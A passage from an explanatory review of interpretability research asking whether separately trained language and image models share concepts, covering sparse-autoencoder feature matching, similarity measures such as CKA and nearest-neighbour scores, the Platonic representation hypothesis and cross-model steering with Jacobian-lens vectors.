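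To measure whether a feature kept its role, Chen and colleagues multiplied its strength at each token by how much it raised the score of the next token, then correlated these products between the two models. Structural features carried over fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to carry over either very well or hardly at all. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings. However, a feature active on almost any text might count as structural under this test, so part of the difference may be that common features carry over more easily.

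A few GPT-2 small features with known functions kept them in GPT-2 medium. Two belong to a type that other researchers have linked to the spread of a model's predictions, and both retained that type's characteristic properties. A third makes a later part of the network stop drawing on earlier tokens. It did the same in GPT-2 medium, but there it also had the opposite effect on a different part of the network.

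### One dictionary for several models

Chen and colleagues trained their dictionary on one model and then tested whether it fitted another. Other researchers train a single dictionary on several models at once, which makes agreement between the models harder to interpret.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this with four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same numbered list of features. In half of the training steps, the four encoders jointly select which 128 features to use for a stretch of text. In the other half, one model chosen at random determines the features for all four. Training penalises errors in rebuilding each model's activation, both from its own feature strengths and from those of the other models.

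The shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. When each model selected its 128 features independently, an average of 59 were common to all four. A feature's strength was also much more closely correlated across models than when Ognev and colleagues trained separate dictionaries and matched their features afterwards.

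As Ognev and colleagues acknowledge, the training partly rewards agreement about which features are active and how strongly. They did not train for agreement in meaning, and the evidence for it is fairly good but limited. Descriptions that fitted a feature well in one model usually fitted it in the others, but only 17% of the features had a description clear enough for this test. They also looked for features from 13 families of concepts reported in earlier research, and required each candidate to respond to its concept in all four models. Most candidates failed. Six passed, including one that responds to the same kind of evaluation in two languages.

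Evidence that the models use the features in the same way is weaker. Ognev and colleagues scored each feature on how it relates to a model's input and to its output. Between models, the input scores had a correlation of 0.52 and the output scores 0.48. In their examples, steering with a shared feature pushed every model toward the same concept, but features that only detect particular tokens never steered any of them.

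They also froze the dictionary and added models that hadn't been used to build it. The frozen dictionary described one of these, Hunyuan-1.8B from another developer, as well as a dictionary trained for that model alone did. Because the dictionary was frozen, it can't have been adjusted to fit Hunyuan. But the result doesn't show that a dictionary trained for Hunyuan alone would contain the same features, because Hunyuan's new encoder was trained to select the features already selected for the other models.

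Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built a common activation space, the Universal Activation Bus, by training an encoder and a decoder for each of four models so that the same text would land in nearly the same place whichever model had processed it. They then trained one sparse autoencoder on that space, with 32 active features for each input. For any two models, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in at least one. The average was between 0.59 and 0.61, or about 24 shared features out of 32, whereas chance would give about 0.001. A fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, scored in the same range even though it was added after the autoencoder had been trained.

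The overlap follows largely from how Kim and colleagues built the space, since two activations mapped to nearly the same point will activate nearly the same features. They also excluded models that were hard to align. Before training, they fitted a linear map from each candidate to a reference model and tested whether the map could pick out the matching text from 4,096 options. Candidates succeeded either at least 90% of the time or at most 5%, and they kept only the successful ones. The overlap is therefore an estimate for compatible models, not for language models in general.

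Their test of shared use is more informative because it required no extra training. They took an activation from halfway through one model, translated it through the common space and used a second model's late layers to predict the next token. This prediction matched the second model's own 72–88% of the time, which was 7.5 to 27 percentage points more often than the two intact models agreed with each other. When Kim and colleagues stitched Llama's early layers to Qwen's late ones and asked the combined network which AI model it was, its answer was Qwen. The translation seems to carry over information about the input text, while much of how that information is used depends on the second model.

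An encoder row in a joint dictionary is similar to a linear probe. If several models contain the same information in a readable form, joint training can give it one shared entry, even if separate training would have divided it differently in each model. Such an entry is good evidence that the models share the information, but weaker evidence that each model already had it as a feature.

### One model, two dictionaries

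Researchers can also train a dictionary for each model separately and then look for matching features. They usually find matches for only a minority of features, which might mean that the models have different concepts. This match rate needs to be compared with the rate between two dictionaries for the same model, just as a stitch between two models needs to be compared with a self-stitch.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features one-to-one to make the paired directions as similar as possible, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities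 were at least 0.7.

Autoencoders from different training runs shared only 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the others. The overlap depended on the autoencoders' design, and those trained with an older sparsity method agreed more. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for "the" and similar common words in legal documents. A single autoencoder therefore misses some meaningful features that would appear in another training run.

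A low match between two models' dictionaries is therefore poor evidence that the models differ, because two dictionaries for the same model may match no better. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features the model uses.

Two good dictionaries can share no features. Suppose a model's activations spread evenly over a plane. A dictionary with three arrows, pointing at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, can reach any point by scaling and adding at most two of them. So can a dictionary with arrows at 2, 6 and 10 o'clock. But every arrow in one dictionary is at least 60 degrees from every arrow in the other, so no cosine is above 0.5 and no feature counts as shared.

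Something like this seems to happen in real models. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. Many features appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and few were in between. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. Removing unstable features also harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

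Individual unstable features didn't reappear in other runs, but the region of activation space they covered did. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often describe the same region with different directions. But the region's effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole space, so finding it again is much weaker evidence than finding the same feature again. A feature that is active in one text out of ten thousand has little effect on average, but it could still be the one an overseer most needs to find.

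### When do two features count as the same?

Several studies from October and November 2026 tested how much these results depend on the amount of training data, the size of the dictionary and the definition of a match.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million activations with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner for 66.6% of the features in the dictionary trained on 5 million activations, but only 2.2% also passed the 0.7 test. With 50 million activations, 28.9% passed.

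The lower standard lets in some very poor matches, such as a feature for medical topics paired with a feature for mathematical expressions and code. The small dictionaries also rebuilt the model's activations nearly as well as the large one. As Ghosh and colleagues point out, two dictionaries can do the same job without containing the same features.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the best case that true features exist. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most *K* features from a fixed dictionary, that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and that the features in any small group point in independent directions. They prove that no other dictionary can then describe every activation exactly with fewer than *K* features at a time, and that a smaller dictionary would need at least 2*K* for some activations. The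 three arrows on the clock face break the assumption of independent directions, which is why there is a rival set.

The theory predicts that a small dictionary will contain the most common features and that larger ones will keep them while adding rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text, some of which overlapped, shared 26–59% of their features. The median share was 1% for a standard method that picks the directions of greatest variance.

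These are good results for stability, but they don't show that different models share features, because Peng and colleagues only compared dictionaries for the same model. The results also may not hold for the inner layers of a chatbot, because embedding models produce one activation for a whole passage.

Most of these studies match features by direction. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare this with checking whether features are active on the same inputs and whether removing them changes the model's output in the same way. They prove that matching by direction and matching by activity can give completely different results. For example, a feature for dogs outdoors in one dictionary and a feature for dogs indoors in another could have the same direction but never be active together. Two features could also always be active together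 even if their directions are at right angles. Such features can even have the same effect on the output, if the later layers process them in the same way.

Suvorikova and colleagues also found partial matches. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, two dictionaries each had a feature for words such as "mom" and "dad". When the researchers divided each feature's activity among its possible partners, about 99% of the first feature's activity went to the second, but this accounted for only 55% of the second's activity. Whether the two are the same feature has no yes-or-no answer, and a 0.7 threshold would hide that.

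In larger models, features that made up about 10% of a dictionary's activity accounted for 28–40% of the measured difference between dictionaries. Much of the difference therefore comes from features that are weak or rarely active, which is consistent with what Gerasimov and colleagues found using a different method.

### Models that agree and still get it wrong

Similarity scores avoid the problem of unstable dictionaries because they compare whole activations, but they have a different weakness. Usama and Chang (2026) demonstrate it in *Convergence Without Understanding*, using 16 language models and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of each problem and compared them using CKA. Most of the results are averages over all 91 pairs among 14 of the models.

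| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision | 0.274 |
| Problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of 14 models solved | 0.830 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |

Models were slightly more alike on the problems they failed than on the ones they solved. The opposite should be true if models become alike by discovering the same truths. Pairs that gave different answers were also more alike than pairs that gave the same answer. The two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, did not change the pattern. Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways.

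One hypothesis is that models look alike on hard problems because their attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token matters, spreads more evenly over the text, so each model produces something closer to a plain average of the same input. In six models, attention did spread out more on harder problems, but this correlation does not show that the spread causes the similarity.

The comparison with untrained models is the strongest evidence against inferring shared concepts from similarity scores. An untrained network has no concepts, so a CKA of 0.864 between two of them must come from their design and the input text. A score of 0.8 between two trained language models is therefore evidence of shared concepts only if untrained models score clearly lower on the same test. But the lower score for trained models doesn't prove that training makes their concepts less alike. CKA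 depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, so training could add thousands of shared features and still lower the score by adding a few large differences.

The drop after the decision is harder to interpret. Usama and Chang place the decision at the first layer where a linear probe can predict, better than chance, whether the model will answer correctly, but the model may settle on its answer at a different layer. They also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, so the size of the drop seems to depend on how they group the layers. Low CKA also doesn't rule out that one model can use another's representations, as the stitching experiments on image networks showed.

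Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly was right 66% of the time on another model, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a larger test. This suggests that the models barely use this information, but the probe had found little to remove.

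Steering is less vulnerable to the objection about untrained networks, because a similar design would not explain why a vector computed in one Gemma model makes the other answer in a particular language. The vector must correspond to something the second model has learned and uses when it writes. So far, Chen and colleagues have shown this for some languages but not others, and only between two models of the same family.

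## Do image models and text models form the same concepts?

Two language models may form similar concepts because they learned from much the same text. Shared text is less likely to explain a match between an image model and a text model, since one receives pixels and the other words.

### A linear map from pictures to words

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) ran an early test that joined an image model to a language model with a single linear map. The language model was GPT-J, which has six billion parameters and had learned from text alone. The map turned an image model's activations into vectors like those GPT-J normally receives for words, and GPT-J then continued the phrase "A picture of". The researchers trained only the map, using three million captioned pictures, and left both models unchanged.

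The three image models compared here learned from different amounts of language. CLIP learned from captions, NFRN50 learned to sort pictures into ImageNet's thousand categories, and BEIT learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures, without labels or captions. The caption score below measures how closely the wording of the generated captions matches captions written by people. The last column shows how often GPT-J named the right animal in pictures of 50 kinds of animal.

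| Image model | Language in its training | Caption score | Right animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captions | 43.9 | 59% |
| NFRN50 | Category labels | 28.5 | 43% |
| BEIT | None | 18.9 | 13% |
| NFRN50, untrained | None | 5.0 | 0.4% |

With BEIT, GPT-J usually named the wrong animal, but its wrong answers were about as close to the truth as its wrong answers with CLIP. For example, it might call a squirrel a rabbit. But BEIT's activations didn't help GPT-J answer questions about pictures. After four worked examples, it answered 31.7% correctly with BEIT and 37.0% with no picture.

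BEIT's weakness came from its training, not its design. When Merullo and colleagues used a version of BEIT that had also been trained on category labels, the caption score rose from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's. In linear probes, the original BEIT also separated fine categories less well than the other trained models, so the map had little information about distinctions such as squirrel versus rabbit to carry over.

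Merullo and colleagues conclude that image models and text models have similarly structured concepts. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they trained the map between the models to produce the right captions. Smith and colleagues found with image networks that a map trained this way can match well-separated clusters to almost any answers. Near misses in the captions don't settle the question either. If BEIT represents squirrels and rabbits similarly, any linear map will send them to nearby points, so GPT-J will tend to describe them similarly whether or not it arranges animals as BEIT does.

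### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A comparison of shape avoids this problem because it needs no trained map. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses such a comparison to support a broader claim, that as networks grow and learn from more data and more tasks, they converge on one shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, pictures and text are shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner could work out that world from either.

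Their measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. It needs a set of *n* pictures, each with a caption. For picture *i*, let *S*(*i*) be the *k* other pictures closest to it in the image model. For its caption, let *T*(*i*) be the *k* other captions closest to it in the language model. The score is the average overlap,

score = (1/*n*) Σ |*S*(*i*) ∩ *T*(*i*)| / *k*,

where the sum runs over all the pairs and the bars count the members that both sets contain. Suppose *k* is 10. If the pictures closest to a photograph of a lighthouse and the captions closest to its caption have two entries in common, the lighthouse scores 0.2. Identical arrangements score 1, and unrelated ones score about *k*/(*n* − 1).

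Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and set *k* to 10, so the score expected by chance was about 0.01. They compared every layer of each language model with every layer of each image model and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better image models also shared more neighbours with language models.

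The highest score was only 0.16, though, so even the best pairs shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a real difference between the models. They also accept that images and text can each convey things the other cannot. For example, no caption fully describes a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". In a preliminary test, more detailed captions raised the agreement.

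The trend also depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found a very weak trend, even among models trained on the same kind of data. They argue that CKA is too strict because it counts the similarity of every pair of inputs, including unrelated pairs such as an orange and Bill Gates. This defence is reasonable, but it narrows the claim, because two models could match on which things are most alike and still differ in how they arrange everything else.

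### Fifteen million pictures instead of a thousand

In a set of only 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. If the set contains one photograph of a car and a few of lorries, both models will match the car to the lorries because nothing is closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With millions of candidates, an image model might match a car to another car photographed from the same angle, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car.

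They used DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, and the language model OpenLLaMA. The table gives the agreement for different numbers of neighbours.

| Neighbours compared | 1,024 candidates | 15 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| Nearest 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Nearest 1% | 0.135 | Roughly unchanged |

The nearest 1% of 15 million candidates is 150,000 pictures, enough to cover a broad category. The two models still agree about such groups but hardly ever about the closest matches within them. Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared video and audio models with a language model.

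A larger collection is a harder test for any pair of models, since slight differences can reorder neighbours that are almost equally close. But two language models, or two image models, did much better than mixed pairs, still scoring between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections.

Even this control is not quite fair, because two image models are given the same picture, while a language model gets only a caption, which may not mention the angle of the car. Some of the fall in agreement could therefore come from what captions omit rather than from a difference in concepts. To check this, Koepke and colleagues had another model write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet pictures. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to around 100 to 250 words, and it stayed well below the agreement between two image models. Missing detail seems to explain part of the gap, though even 500 words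 may leave out some of what makes two pictures look alike.

On these ImageNet pictures, Koepke and colleagues also ranked all pairs of inputs by distance in each model and correlated the two rankings. The correlation between an image model and a language model was only 51–58% as high as that between two image models. When both correlations were computed only for pairs within a single category, however, the figure was 77–85%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share only coarse structure, but the second result suggests that they share some finer structure too. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) likewise reports that they share subtle distinctions.

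Koepke and colleagues also question the trend. When they searched a million Wikipedia pictures instead of 1,024 and compared the ten nearest neighbours, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2. The trend returned when they compared the nearest 1%. They then repeated the original small test with 55 language models, many of them newer. The newer models scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge but did not show the rise in agreement that the old trend predicted. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction.

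### How much agreement would chance produce?

Larger models can also seem more alike for purely statistical reasons. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two, which they call the width and depth confounders.

Width is the number of numbers in an activation. Suppose two networks produce nothing but independent random noise, with *d* numbers per activation and a variance of 1 in each. The true covariance between any neuron in one network and any neuron in the other is 0. In a sample of *n* inputs, though, the measured covariance will be slightly off, and its square averages 1/(*n* − 1). There are *d*² such pairs of neurons, and the top of the CKA fraction adds up all their squares. For this noise, CKA comes out at roughly

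*d* / (*n* + *d*).

With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 numbers per activation, two networks with nothing in common would have a CKA of about 0.8. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still tends to grow with width. The nearest-neighbour score almost entirely avoids this problem because its chance level depends only on *k* and *n*.

Researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models tend to score higher by chance. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while a 24-layer model and an 80-layer one have 1,920. The highest of 1,920 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

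Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They reassign the captions to the wrong pictures, repeat the entire comparison, including the choice of the best layers, and do this many times. They then find a threshold τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. If the real score is *s* and the maximum is 1, the corrected score is

max((*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0.

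They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the same Wikipedia pictures as Huh and colleagues. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores did not increase systematically with size. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. As the models improved, they evidently placed more of the same inputs near each other, but their overall arrangements of the inputs did not become more alike.

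A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances found no agreement after the correction, so the distances between neighbours did not match across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, in which models converge only on which items are near each other. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. It is weaker, because two models can have the same neighbours without having the same overall arrangement.

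### Where the results conflict

Gröger and colleagues found that local agreement survives, while Koepke and colleagues found that it collapses. The findings conflict mostly because the two groups use "local" differently. Gröger and colleagues compared the ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024, or about 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues also found stable agreement at 1%, but they call it coarse because the nearest 1% of a varied collection may share little more than a category. Gröger and colleagues did not test larger collections, so their hypothesis is supported for neighbourhoods of about 1% but not for the very closest matches.

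The results for overall arrangement are harder to compare. In the ImageNet study, the CKA between image and language models reached 83–92% of the CKA between two image models, which seems high if global agreement is mostly an illusion. But Gröger and colleagues mainly asked whether agreement increases as models improve, and agreement could be high without increasing. The two studies also used different captions.

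*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out another reason why the two measures can disagree. If every distance in one model is the square of the corresponding distance in another, every input has the same neighbours in both models, but CKA is below 1 because the distances aren't proportional. The loss of the trend in CKA therefore doesn't prove that the models order inputs differently. The paper also notes that the contrast between CKA and the nearest-neighbour score may depend partly on reporting the best pair of layers.

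High CKA can also come almost entirely from categories. An abstract from a 2026 workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, makes this case for image models under the title *Dogs aren’t Cars*. A small example shows how it happens. Suppose two models each represent a picture with two numbers. The first separates dogs from cars in the same way in both models and has a variance of 9. The second records finer detail and has a variance of 1, but each model records something different, so the second numbers are uncorrelated. Then

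CKA = 9² / (9² + 1²) = 81/82 ≈ 0.99.

If the researcher now uses only pictures of dogs, the first number no longer varies and CKA falls to 0, even though the models haven't changed.

*Dogs aren't Cars* reports a similar effect in real models, where restricting the pictures to dog breeds revealed disagreements that a broader set had hidden. The models with the highest CKA were also the smallest in the comparison. The abstract suggests that they had too little capacity to develop distinctive representations and relied on the categories any competent classifier needs. If so, high agreement can indicate a crude representation as well as an accurate one.

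### Do cleaner captions change the result?

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the newer language models had broken the trend or poor captions had hidden it. The study compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, on several sets of captioned pictures. For each set, it correlated the nearest-neighbour scores with the language models' accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

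| Captions | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| Short, written by a model (CC3M) | 0.26 |
| Short and noisy, from Wikipedia (WIT) | 0.46 |
| Detailed, written by people, then cut to a tenth (DOCCI) | 0.59 |
| Detailed, written by people (DOCCI) | 0.66 |

The trend was clear with the detailed captions and remained when another model summarised them to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain it. Herbst and colleagues think the trend depends on how accurately the captions describe the picture. It also held for a test of science questions, with a correlation of 0.73, but not for mathematics problems, where knowing what things look like is less useful.

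This largely answers the claim that the trend has ended, at least for knowledge tests, but it doesn't answer the objection about coarseness. Herbst and colleagues used the ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024, so they measured agreement about the nearest 1%. They cite the finding that scores fall as the collection grows if the number of neighbours stays fixed.

Image and language models scored at most 0.143 on the Wikipedia pictures and above 0.3 on sets with better captions. For comparison, pairs of models that worked with the same kind of data scored about 0.5. So better captions can more than double the agreement, but image and language models remain much less alike than two image models or two language models.

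Some pairs of separately trained models scored higher than CLIP, even though CLIP was trained specifically to match pictures with captions by placing each picture near its own caption. The score instead measures whether pictures have the same neighbours among pictures as their captions have among captions. A low score therefore doesn't mean that one model's concepts can't be matched with another's.

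Most of the agreement lay in a small part of the models' activation spaces. Herbst and colleagues kept only about 100 of the directions in which a language model's activations varied most, out of between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions, and the score barely fell. Koepke and colleagues, who correlated the rankings of all distances, found the highest agreement with just three directions. Three directions may be enough to separate the broadest categories, but finding the nearest 1% takes many more, so the shared structure is evidently finer than a handful of categories.

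Factors other than size can also increase agreement between text and image models. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text model with 109 million parameters scored 0.184 for agreement with image models, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion. The smaller model was trained by a different method, on text that accompanied 940 million web images. A trend toward greater agreement in larger ordinary language models therefore cannot show that size itself produces shared concepts.

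If the arrangements were similar enough, researchers could match pictures to words without knowing any correct pairs. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this by searching for the pairing that makes the distances in an image model and a language model agree best. It worked for many small problems, and they used it to build a classifier that did better than chance without any captioned pictures. But they also developed a way to find sets of items likely to match well, and Koepke and colleagues note that the method does not scale to large, realistic collections. Dar's similar method was far more reliable between text-embedding models.

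### The Jacobian lens

All the scores so far compare how models arrange inputs, but a model may not use everything in that arrangement. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) instead compares how activations affect models' outputs.

They used the Jacobian lens, a technique that Anthropic researchers had introduced earlier that year in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a language model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction at a chosen layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. It works in three steps:

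1. Run the model on many passages. For each one, calculate how a tiny change to each number at the chosen layer would change each number at the last layer. This table of effects is called a Jacobian.
2. Average the tables over all the passages to get one matrix, *J*. The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular passage.
3. Take the word's output vector *u*, which the model uses to turn its last activation into a score for that word, and calculate *v* = *J*ᵀ*u*.

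The result *v* is the word's lens vector. If someone adds a small vector δ to the activation, the last layer changes by about *J*δ, and the word's score changes by about *u · J*δ, which equals *v · *δ. (This leaves out a rescaling step before the final scores.) Suppose *u* for "dog" is (1, 0), and

*J* = [2 1; 0 1],

with the semicolon separating the rows. Then *v* is (2, 1). Adding 0.1 to the first number of the activation raises the score for "dog" by 0.2, and adding 0.1 to the second raises it by 0.1.

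The same calculation works for an image classifier, with class labels in place of words. Murphy and Brostow call a model's whole set of lens vectors its J-space.

They compare J-spaces by angle, which would mean little if a model's angles could change without affecting its behaviour. Reordering a network's neurons doesn't affect its answers, and some networks allow far more drastic changes of coordinates. But the models in this study rescale each activation to a standard length before using it. Murphy and Brostow prove that this rules out changes that stretch or skew the space, so a model's behaviour fixes the angles between its lens vectors.

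The first test compared the shapes of J-spaces in 23 language models from five families, using a version of CKA that averages 0 for unrelated data regardless of the models' width. For 1,456 words, the average similarity between models from different families rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. The learned layers add to this similarity, but much of it comes from the output vectors, which the models use to score words at the end. Those vectors alone gave 0.64, and models whose middle layers were reset to random weights still scored 0.57.

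### One rotation, fitted on other words

Models might still use similar shapes differently, so the main test was steering. For each of 56 pairs of language models from different families, Murphy and Brostow found the rotation (or reflection) that best mapped the first model's lens vectors for 6,000 words onto the second model's. They then applied it to the first model's vectors for 300 other words, none of which shared a stem with the first 6,000, and added the results to the second model's activations.

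This comes much closer to the test that the earlier stitching experiments lacked, because the rotation is fitted without "dog" and must still put "dog" in the right place.

Murphy and Brostow looked at how pushing a model towards one word affects other words. Pushing it towards "dog" should also raise "puppy", and by more than "carburetor". They measured the changes for 2,499 words and correlated them with the changes that the second model's own vector for "dog" would cause.

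| Map between the language models | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Unrestricted linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or less | 0 or less |

The rotation therefore achieved 92% of the correlation that the unrestricted linear map did, though this figure applies only between language models. Most of the linear map's advantage came from rescaling individual directions.

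Between language models, rotations fitted on ordinary activations did about as well as the lens vectors, with a correlation of 0.81. The lens vectors were more useful when the second model worked with images.

### Steering image models with vectors from text

The model Qwen3-VL answers written questions about pictures. Its image-processing part has no output vectors for words, so Murphy and Brostow traced how each small patch of a picture affected the words of the answer. This gave every word a lens vector in that part of the model. They then subtracted the "dog" vector from the "elephant" vector in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model trained only on text, and rotated the result into Qwen3-VL. When they added it to the patches of a dog photograph, Qwen3-VL answered that the picture showed an elephant.

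The effect depended on where they added the vector. They placed two dog photographs side by side and added it to only one half. In 92% of tests across four language models, Qwen3-VL reported the new object in that half alone. Without the vector, it named the new object in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

The difference vector evidently interacts with what is in the picture, but to some extent it also pushes Qwen3-VL directly towards saying "elephant", as might be expected of lens vectors, which are defined by their effect on words. The vector worked less often on pictures without the original object, where Qwen3-VL named the new object in 38% of unrelated photographs and 26% of plain grey images. It also changed answers to questions about visual attributes that didn't mention the object, raising the share that fitted the new object from 6% to 74%.

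In this case, comparing how the representations are used revealed a match that comparing how they are arranged had missed. Murphy and Brostow found no detectable similarity between the arrangement of Qwen3-VL's raw patch activations and that of the language models, though they did find one for the lens vectors. Yet in a comparison based on the same 512 words, rotated activations still changed the answer 41% of the time, compared with 80% for rotated lens vectors.

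They also steered SDXL, which generates pictures from text. When they added a rotated "fish minus wardrobe" vector, SDXL responded to a prompt for a photograph of a wardrobe by drawing a fish. But they added the vector to the text part of CLIP, which processes SDXL's prompts, so this experiment mainly tests a match between text models. Both SDXL and Qwen3-VL had also learned from pictures paired with text, which could have made them similar to language models.

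To remove that explanation, Murphy and Brostow used 19 ImageNet classifiers that had never received any text. These had learned to assign each picture a number from 1 to 1,000 without being told what the numbers meant. For each pair of classifier and language model, they fitted one rotation on fewer than 600 class names, then tested it on 120 other classes. They also excluded close relatives of the test classes from the fitting.

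The last two rows of the table show how much the target's score rose relative to its competitors' scores. The scale is logarithmic, and a rise of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20.

| Test | Rotation | Unrestricted linear map | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| SDXL draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Language model steers classifier | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
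| Classifier steers language model | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

In all 437 pairs of classifier and language model, steering with a vector learned only from text made the classifier more likely to predict the right class, and steering with a vector learned only from labelled pictures made the language model more likely to write the right word. When the class names were shuffled, the average effect almost vanished. This is the best evidence in this section that image and text models use some concepts in corresponding ways, as well as arranging them similarly.

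The match is far from complete, though. The rotated vectors had only 20–23% of the effect of the receiver's own vectors, and the unrestricted linear map did little better. About two-thirds of the effect on classifiers also went to closely related classes. The intended class rose more than all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. A rotated vector for one breed of dog would thus mostly carry the general concept "dog", with some information about the breed. This fits the earlier evidence that image and text models are most alike on broad categories, and it also shows that some finer distinctions carry over.

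Human language also influenced the classifiers indirectly. ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database of English words, so English nouns determined which pictures counted as the same kind of thing. Murphy and Brostow found no comparable match for DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned without labels. Even with a simple classifier on top, these models agreed with language models less than versions with random middle layers did, and larger ones did worse. Merullo and colleagues had found something similar with BEIT, whose activations led to much better captions once it had also learned from labels.

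Koepke and Herbst and their colleagues found that DINOv2 and DINOv3 agree with language models about broad neighbourhoods, so labels aren't necessary for all shared structure. Labels may still be necessary for a model to use its concepts the way a language model uses words. Every concept in these experiments had a class label or a word that the language models store as a single token, and the lens cannot test concepts outside that vocabulary.

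## Why would separately trained systems share concepts?

Image classifiers and language models have partly similar concepts of a dog. Whether other systems will have similar concepts too depends on the cause of the similarity. The cause might be in the world, in what training rewards, or in properties that most current models share.

### Three pressures towards one solution

Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures that could push networks towards the same representation.

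Separately trained systems might share concepts because each has to perform many tasks. Many representations can separate day from night, but far fewer can also separate dogs from wolves and judge distances, so each added task rules out some solutions. By this reasoning, we should expect agreement only among general-purpose systems. A program that predicts protein shapes and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common.

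The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, small networks may be unable to express it and may learn different approximations instead. Larger networks can get closer to it, and therefore to each other. For this to apply across different kinds of training, each kind must have roughly the same best representation.

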